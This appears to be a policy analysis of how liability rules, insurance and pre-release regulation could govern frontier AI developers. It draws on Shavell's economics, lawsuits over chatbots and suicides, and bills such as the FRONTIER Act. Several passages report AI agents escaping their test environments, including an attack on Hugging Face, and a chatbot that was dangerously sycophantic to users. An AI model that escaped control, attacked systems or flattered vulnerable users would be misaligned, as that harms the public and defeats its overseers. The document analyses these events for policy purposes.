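Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, does not require proof of carelessness or a defect. The patient would win by showing that the agent caused her injury, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

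| Rule | What the patient must show besides harm and cause | How the developer might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless | It took reasonable precautions |
| Product liability | The agent is a defective product | No safer design was practical, or the agent is a service |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Nothing more | The activity is not unusually dangerous |

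The choice of liability rule can decide whether a claim goes forward. In lawsuits accusing social media companies of harming young users, a California court dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim continue, according to its later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024).

A negligence rule also leaves some of the risk with the public. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and one release in a thousand still ends in disaster, the developer owes the victims nothing. Strict liability makes the developer count that remaining risk when it decides whether to release the model.

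### When courts do better than regulators

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better when companies know much more than officials, because it lets the companies choose their own precautions. A frontier developer knows more about its own model, but a government may know more about who wants to misuse it. A public tester that examines several companies' models can also compare them.

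A developer could easily pay the patient's $2 million, but it could not pay for a deadly epidemic. If the damage would bankrupt the developer anyway, the developer has little financial reason to care how much larger the damage becomes.

The chance of a lawsuit varies just as much. A family suing over a chatbot's advice often has the whole conversation in writing, while someone whose attacker used an open-weight model may never learn that a model was involved. People also rarely sue over small losses. If a faulty model costs a million people $20 each, the damage is $20 million, but no victim would hire a lawyer to recover that share. A class action, in which many victims sue together, can help if someone notices the pattern.

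Checking harmless products costs money, which is a reason to rely on liability for the many businesses that use AI in ordinary ways. That reason is weaker for frontier models because there are few of them. Checking a dozen models a year would probably cost much less than the litigation after one very bad release.

For AI, then, Shavell's considerations favour liability for a chatbot's bad tax advice and regulation to prevent help with a biological weapon. Because the same model can do both, neither tool is enough on its own. Shavell reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little about each company's risks, and liability alone fails because some companies escape lawsuits and others can't pay. Using both is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower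 minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies with larger risks to do more. This works only if victims can still sue a company that has met the minimum.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may be liable for. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. His example is an electric utility with $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

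Suppose a developer can spend $0.5 billion on precautions that cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The expected damage falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, a saving to society of twice what the precautions cost, so the developer should take them. But a developer with assets of $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss falls only from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. It would be spending $0.5 billion to save $0.1 billion, so it doesn't take the precautions.

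More generally, let *c* be the cost of the precautions, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of disaster without and with them, *L* the damage and *A* the company's assets. Society should want the precautions if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*.

A company under strict liability will take them only if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*A*, *L*).

With the numbers above, the company needs assets of more than $50 billion before the precautions pay for themselves. Under a negligence rule it needs only $25 billion, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Taking care therefore saves it 2 percent of its assets instead of 1 percent.

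| Company's assets | Saved by taking care under strict liability | Saved by taking care under negligence | Does it spend the $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| $30 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Only under negligence |
| $100 billion or more | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on the company knowing what a court will accept as proper care, and that is far from settled for frontier models.

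A developer worth more than a trillion dollars, however, could pay the whole $100 billion. It saves $1 billion by spending $0.5 billion, so liability gives it roughly the right incentive. The largest AI companies are therefore much less judgment-proof than they were as start-ups.

Even a trillion-dollar company may be unable to pay victims in full, because its market value depends mostly on the profits that investors expect, and a disaster would lower those expectations. If it lost more than 95 percent of its value, it would have less than $50 billion left to pay victims. A company that foresaw this would again find the precautions too expensive. The chance of escaping a lawsuit further weakens the incentive to take them. If victims had only a 40 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model, even a company that could pay in full would expect the precautions to save it just $0.4 billion.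 A developer more optimistic than society about the risk would expect to save even less.

No company could pay for the worst harms, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so an epidemic that killed a million people would do over $10 trillion of damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $100 billion to cut the chance of such an epidemic from 2 to 1 percent. A company with $1 trillion can lose only that much, so it would spend at most $10 billion on the same reduction.

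### Insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they may cause. Shavell explains that they will not buy enough cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. If a developer worth $10 billion insured itself against a $100 billion disaster, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for such losses.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to be careful. At a 2 percent chance of disaster, a fair premium is $2 billion. If the insurer can verify that the developer has taken the precautions, which cost $500 million, the premium falls to $1 billion. If the insurer can't verify them, the premium stays at $2 billion either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An insurer would therefore need much the same access to models and internal records as outside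 evaluators do. Compulsory insurance would also work as a check before release, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model.

The main difficulty is finding insurers willing to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude these risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A fault in a widely used model might produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers can absorb less easily than one large loss. They also have no long record of AI losses from which to calculate premiums.

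Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American law requires each plant's owner to buy about $500 million of private insurance, and all the owners must contribute more after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool of AI developers could pay for much larger harms than a small developer could alone, and its members would have a reason to watch one another. But the nuclear law also caps the owners' liability at the size of their pool, so victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

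### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). Because courts can't collect enough money after a catastrophe, he would have them collect some of it earlier, from companies whose models cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. These companies would pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but here they would represent the risk of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

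In the example above, the $10 billion developer would leave $90 billion of the damage from a disaster unpaid. At a 2 percent chance of disaster, the public's expected loss is $1.8 billion. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 30 percent chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $6 billion for a near miss would add the missing $1.8 billion to what the developer expects to pay. If the precautions halve both chances, the developer saves an expected $0.9 billion in punitive damages and $0.1 billion in ordinary ones. This total of $1 billion equals society's gain, so the developer has good reason to spend the $0.5 billion on precautions.

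This works only if the near miss and the disaster have the same cause. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice provides little evidence about whether it would help another make a pathogen. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such estimates. American law is another obstacle, because states generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $1 million of harm, the award in this example would be 6,000 times the compensation.

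Weil's proposal could also encourage companies to hide near misses. Much of what outsiders know about models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 comes from the companies' own accounts. If each account could cost a company billions, companies would publish fewer of them unless the law required it.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill on strict liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models powerful enough to cause such harm that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

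This bill would help the patient in the hospital example only if many others had suffered too, though she could still sue under existing law. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, which the institute considers impossible when a few companies hold the evidence. They could claim the full amount from any frontier developer in the model's chain of development, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to a smaller business that used its model.

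Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a company may still be unable to pay. The bill applies to the harms most likely to exceed a developer's assets, and according to Shavell's analysis, a company that can't pay in full may be less careful under strict liability than under negligence. The bill would probably be most useful for disasters costing between $1 billion and several tens of billions, which the largest developers could survive and would badly want to avoid.

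The rule for open-weight models is severe. For five years after publishing the weights, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version, even though it could not recall or fix those versions. This seems fair in that the developer chose to give up control, but it may amount to a ban for a small company. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States might ignore the rule.

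### The case against relying on tort law

Ball accepts that tort law is important in governing AI. Judges can adapt it to real harms as they appear, and he often prefers this to passing laws about imagined ones. In his 2025 framework, he objects mainly to making frontier developers pay for harm their customers cause by misusing a model.

In his central argument, Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody expects it to pay when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. The law protects these companies because people can use such basic services for almost anything. Liability usually covers harm that a company could reasonably have foreseen. Intelligence is involved in everything people do, so Ball doubts that a court could consider any misuse of an intelligent machine unforeseeable to its maker.

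Ball also thinks that lawsuits reach the wrong companies and cost too much. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a business misuses an agent that a small Chinese start-up has built on an Anthropic model, Anthropic is the easiest target, even if it contributed little to the harm. About half of the money awarded in American tort cases goes to victims and the rest to lawyers and other expenses, whereas a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines pays out about 85 percent to victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggling to find insurance. Ball fears that one bad ruling by a judge or jury with no expertise in AI could set American developers back for months while their Chinese rivals continue.

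The comparison between AI developers and power companies is strong for ordinary software built on a model, but weaker for a chatbot. A power company can't tell which customers are using its electricity to commit crimes, but an AI company can often read what a user asks, refuse to answer and close the account, and its own product writes the reply. Courts could require a developer to use these powers reasonably without making it responsible for everything its customers do. They would still have to decide which misuse the developer should have caught, which is hard.

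Ball's objection also has little force against claims for harm caused by a company's own agents. He writes that few people would dispute a developer's liability if a model escaped from its test environment and began to defraud strangers. That case was hypothetical when he published this in April 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

Ball proposes certification instead of liability for misuse. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that signed up. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body that ignored violations could lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

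This would give companies clearer duties than a jury could, and would encourage them to act before anyone was harmed. However, a stranger injured by someone using a certified model could usually recover nothing from its maker, even if the maker had been somewhat careless. Shavell's model supports combining a standard with continued liability. Ball instead offers an exemption from liability to companies that meet the standard, because his scheme is voluntary and needs some reward for joining. A legislature that made the standard compulsory could leave liability in place.

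### What happened in the first cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). In May 2025 the court let most of the case continue. It treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the families suing AI companies, notes that Google and Character Technologies' two founders also had to stay in the case.

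This ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her case but did not decide whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement spares a family a painful trial and pays it sooner, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, so other developers learned little about what the law requires of them. The lawsuit may still have helped change the product. In autumn 2025, while the case was pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company also faced bad publicity and questions from lawmakers, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone.

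The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Courthouse News, they say that ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to encouraging his suicidal thoughts, and their claims include failure to warn. OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI has denied causing his death. It said in November 2025 that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

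Seven more lawsuits followed that November, claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). According to Tech Justice Law, one complaint challenges the company's strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens. OpenAI defends this strategy, which it calls iterative deployment, as a safety method, so a jury may have to decide whether it was careless.

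These cases are moving slowly. In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court brought 12 of them together on 3 February, over the opposition of Raine's father, and paused them all until a new judge took charge. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after the order. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still fighting in San Francisco on 1 December, 15 months after the Raines sued.

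The social media cases suggest that the wait for a trial may be long. The court let the negligence claim continue in October 2023, and *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that the first trial would begin in January 2026, more than two years later. An AI company may release and replace a model in half that time. Courts can still compensate victims and give companies guidance for their next product, but they are too slow to tell a company whether its current model is acceptable.

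### What is hard to prove

Chat transcripts give the families suing OpenAI better evidence than most accident victims have, but they can't prove what caused a suicide. The person may have been ill for years, and the company can argue that he would have died even without the chatbot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases in the original consolidation request, with victims aged 16 to 48. Each family will have to show how the chatbot affected that person, even if all of them can share the evidence about how OpenAI designed it.

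People harmed by a user of an AI system must also connect the system to the user's actions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, says that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt a related case because it overlapped with one in state court, but the judge refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

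Liability can depend heavily on what the company knew. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of failing to report the shooter to the authorities although it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI has a stronger defense when it had no such warning. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A rule based only on what a company knew would give it a reason not to look for warning signs, so courts may also have to ask what it should have looked for.

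State governments have avoided part of this problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit under consumer protection law. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed suits that mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To win on that charge, a state generally has to show that the company misled customers, which is easier than proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

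These suits cover more than chatbots. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Companies may be less frank about future incidents if their admissions are quoted in complaints.

There is no obvious way to sue over an AI catastrophe before it happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt courts would stop a company from building a dangerous model based on fear of a disaster.

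### American bills

Several members of Congress want to settle by statute what the courts are working out slowly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, so companies could no longer argue that their software is a service. According to a critical review by Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, victims could sue over a careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A product that broke a safety rule would be considered defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses, while obeying the rule would count only as evidence in the company's favour.

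That last provision is close to the best policy under Shavell's model, because a company would still have a reason to do more than the minimum. The bill also partly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay, since a victim could claim from the business that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. But this may put the cost on a business with little power to fix the model. Lanphear also objects that some harms on the list, such as the "distortion of a person's behavior", are vague, and thinks the bill unlikely to pass as written.

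After the escapes of summer 2026, attention turned to agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under criminal and civil law. The main federal law on computer crime punishes people who break in intentionally, so it fits badly when a model breaks in without any person intending it. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the sponsors argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal penalties could also influence executives of a company too poor to pay damages. But they might discourage useful security tests unless the law clearly protects testers who contain their models properly.

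On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, published a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties, such as the patient in the hospital example, to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A separate Senate draft, reported in September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

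### Europe's two directives

The European Union has gone further on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

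The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's case is likely to be right. Companies remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates, which suits models that change every few weeks. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so in the hospital example the patient could recover her losses, including medically recognised psychological harm, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own.

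A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as a hospital's claim for its own losses, therefore still depend on each country's law.

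The revised directive keeps a defence that lets a company escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the company's control. Member states may limit this defence in some cases. It could matter a great deal for frontier models because, where it applies, a developer might avoid paying for harm from faults that no test could have found.

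## Who may stop a release: laws and bills

As of early December 2026, no American or European law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. China requires permission for chatbots and similar services that are open to the public. European regulators can intervene after release, but it is unclear who can in the United States. Most proposals in Washington would give someone that power, though OpenAI's would not.

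The first four rows of the table describe law or policy already in force, and the others are proposals.

| Law or proposal | Before release | Who judges the model | Standard | Who can stop it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The developer | The developer's own framework | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce serious risks, notify the European Commission | The developer, then the Commission | Adequate control of "systemic" risks | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
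| China's rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register the service | The internet regulator | Mostly rules on content | The regulator | Suspension of the service |
| White House order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Federal testers, if the company agrees | None | Nobody, under the order | None |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Publish a framework and a report on the model | A licensed auditor, for the largest companies | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison, for defying an order |
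| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in Energy Department tests | The Energy Department | No pass mark | The government, if the company refuses to take part | At least $1 million a day |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undergo a CAISI evaluation | CAISI | No pass mark | Nobody | Left open |
| Anthropic's June framework | Test for catastrophic risks and publish the results | The developer and an outside evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophe with safeguards on | An agency or a court | Fines that grow with revenue |
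| Senate talks | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Disputed | A duty of care | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled |

### The states

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill stricter than any law an American state has now. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting.

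A year later he signed SB 53, which contains no such ban and has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessment results, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

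Under SB 53, a developer may release a model even if its tests go badly. The developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework or misleads the public, but not if the framework was weak from the start, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. Publishing the frameworks reduces this incentive somewhat, because outsiders can compare companies' promises.

New York similarly weakened its bill. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the state laws with a federal draft.

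OpenAI describes the three states' laws as an emerging consensus that Congress could adopt. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology paper that examines OpenAI's proposal closely, finds less agreement. The existing state, European and voluntary schemes use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so combining them would take substantial work.

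### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold one-tenth of California's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which may be months before release. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

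Nobody has to approve the results before the model goes on sale. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, officials test the model by asking it questions and can demand changes, so the process comes close to approval. American opponents of pre-release checks tend not to mention that Chinese companies sometimes have to wait for permission. The assessment concentrates on what a chatbot says, including about politics,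 so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

### An American order that turned out not to be the last word

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets companies give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Its successor, the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, is also voluntary.

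The Commerce Department then used older law to stop a model. In a letter of 12 June, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that covered even the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5 had been public for three days (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

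The government did not publish the letter at first, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to foreigners, but a person who uses a model on the company's computers receives answers, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have treated the answers as the controlled items, but notes that the letter named the models and that the department has said potential access alone does not count as release.

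The United States therefore has no law written for stopping a dangerous model, but its administration is willing to stretch other laws. This should worry both camps, because the government can take a company's product off the market without publishing its reasons, and a court might rule against an official who is responding to a real emergency.

### How the FRONTIER Act works

The most detailed bill in Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). As introduced, it applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and it places more duties on larger companies.

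| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed auditor who judges whether the precautions are good enough |

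In *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy welcomes the lowest tier because an earlier draft exempted rich laboratories with no revenue. King still sees a gap above that tier, where the duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the duties in the first row. King would make either test sufficient. Parshall and King also object that officials could raise the computation threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

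The bill deals with limited release and internal use better than most. Giving a model to selected customers counts as deployment, though a company can send its report to the government confidentially if security requires it. Every three months, large developers must report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An incident is reportable even if nobody gets hurt. Parshall reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning about it.

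The yearly auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed auditor of a very large company, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, also judges whether the framework is adequate. It can see unredacted records and sends its reports to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it.

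However, the company chooses this auditor. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent auditor. King seems right about slowness, but a developer may also prefer an auditor who asks for little. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its June policy framework and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main check on auditors is that they can lose their licence if models they have verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

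Khan questions whether the country needs private auditors. Governments usually license them when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner, and developers would not be paying them.

### Benefits against catastrophe

The licensed auditor must decide whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

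This standard requires neither proof of safety nor proof of harm. It is close to the rule of approving a product when the chance of harm is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). Because it includes the losses from holding a model back, it avoids Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

The bill's definition is also surprisingly permissive. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. A monitor costing $100 million that halved the chance of disaster would cut the expected harm by $5 billion, and a court applying the usual negligence test would expect the company to install it. The bill's definition would not require the monitor, because the model already passes without it. The definition also tolerates more risk as the expected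 benefits grow, so a model expected to bring $500 billion could pass with a 40 percent chance of the same disaster.

Congress could fix this by also requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. It could also specify that only benefits beyond those of existing models count, since the bill refers simply to the model's benefits.

The harder problem is that auditors don't know the probabilities. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so a benefit of $20 billion could be larger or smaller than the harm. Burdens of proof are meant to decide such cases. The bill refers to precautions "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which suggests that the company must persuade the auditor, but it would be better to state this explicitly.

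Failing the test does not stop a release either. The auditor recommends corrections, the company has 14 days to answer, and the auditor then gives an opinion on the answer. The company faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for skipping these steps, but none for failing the test. In principle, it could publish an auditor's finding that its model's risks outweigh its benefits and keep selling the model. Few companies would want a jury to see such a finding, so it might still have a strong effect.

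The reviews are also not tied to launches, so a new model can go on sale before the auditor has assessed it. An auditor must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier finding. Officials can order an extra review.

### Emergency orders

The power to stop a model belongs to the Commerce Secretary, and it covers development and internal use as well as release. It works in stages:

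1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
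4. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, a final order can replace the provisional one for 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while. Its executives would probably worry more about the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

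The word "imminent" may limit the bill's emergency power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A model on sale today could therefore present such a risk even if nobody expected a disaster for years. The emergency power also doesn't depend on the benefits test, so a Secretary might suspend a model that an auditor had passed. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the argument by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

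An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but not unrelated people who have already downloaded the weights. The Secretary would therefore have to act before an open-weight model is published.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the events of June, but it is incomplete because an official could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

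The Secretary may not hear of a danger in time. Parshall points out that only the licensed auditors of the very large companies must refer an emergency to the Secretary, and they have 72 hours to do so. The department would receive incident reports from smaller developers, but the bill gives it no power to demand documents or summon witnesses about those incidents. The bill also omits the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, which is strange after OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

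A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do much of the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes this post in a single line of its list of definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill appropriates no money for the office.

### Supporters, critics and rival plans

The FRONTIER Act has won praise from people who usually disagree. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises its light touch. The bill gives safety groups the outside auditors and emergency brake they want, but still lets developers release models without prior approval, as advocates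 of fast release prefer. Praise is expected in a sponsor's press release, but several of the supporters quoted also have reservations. Encode wrote that important issues remain, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

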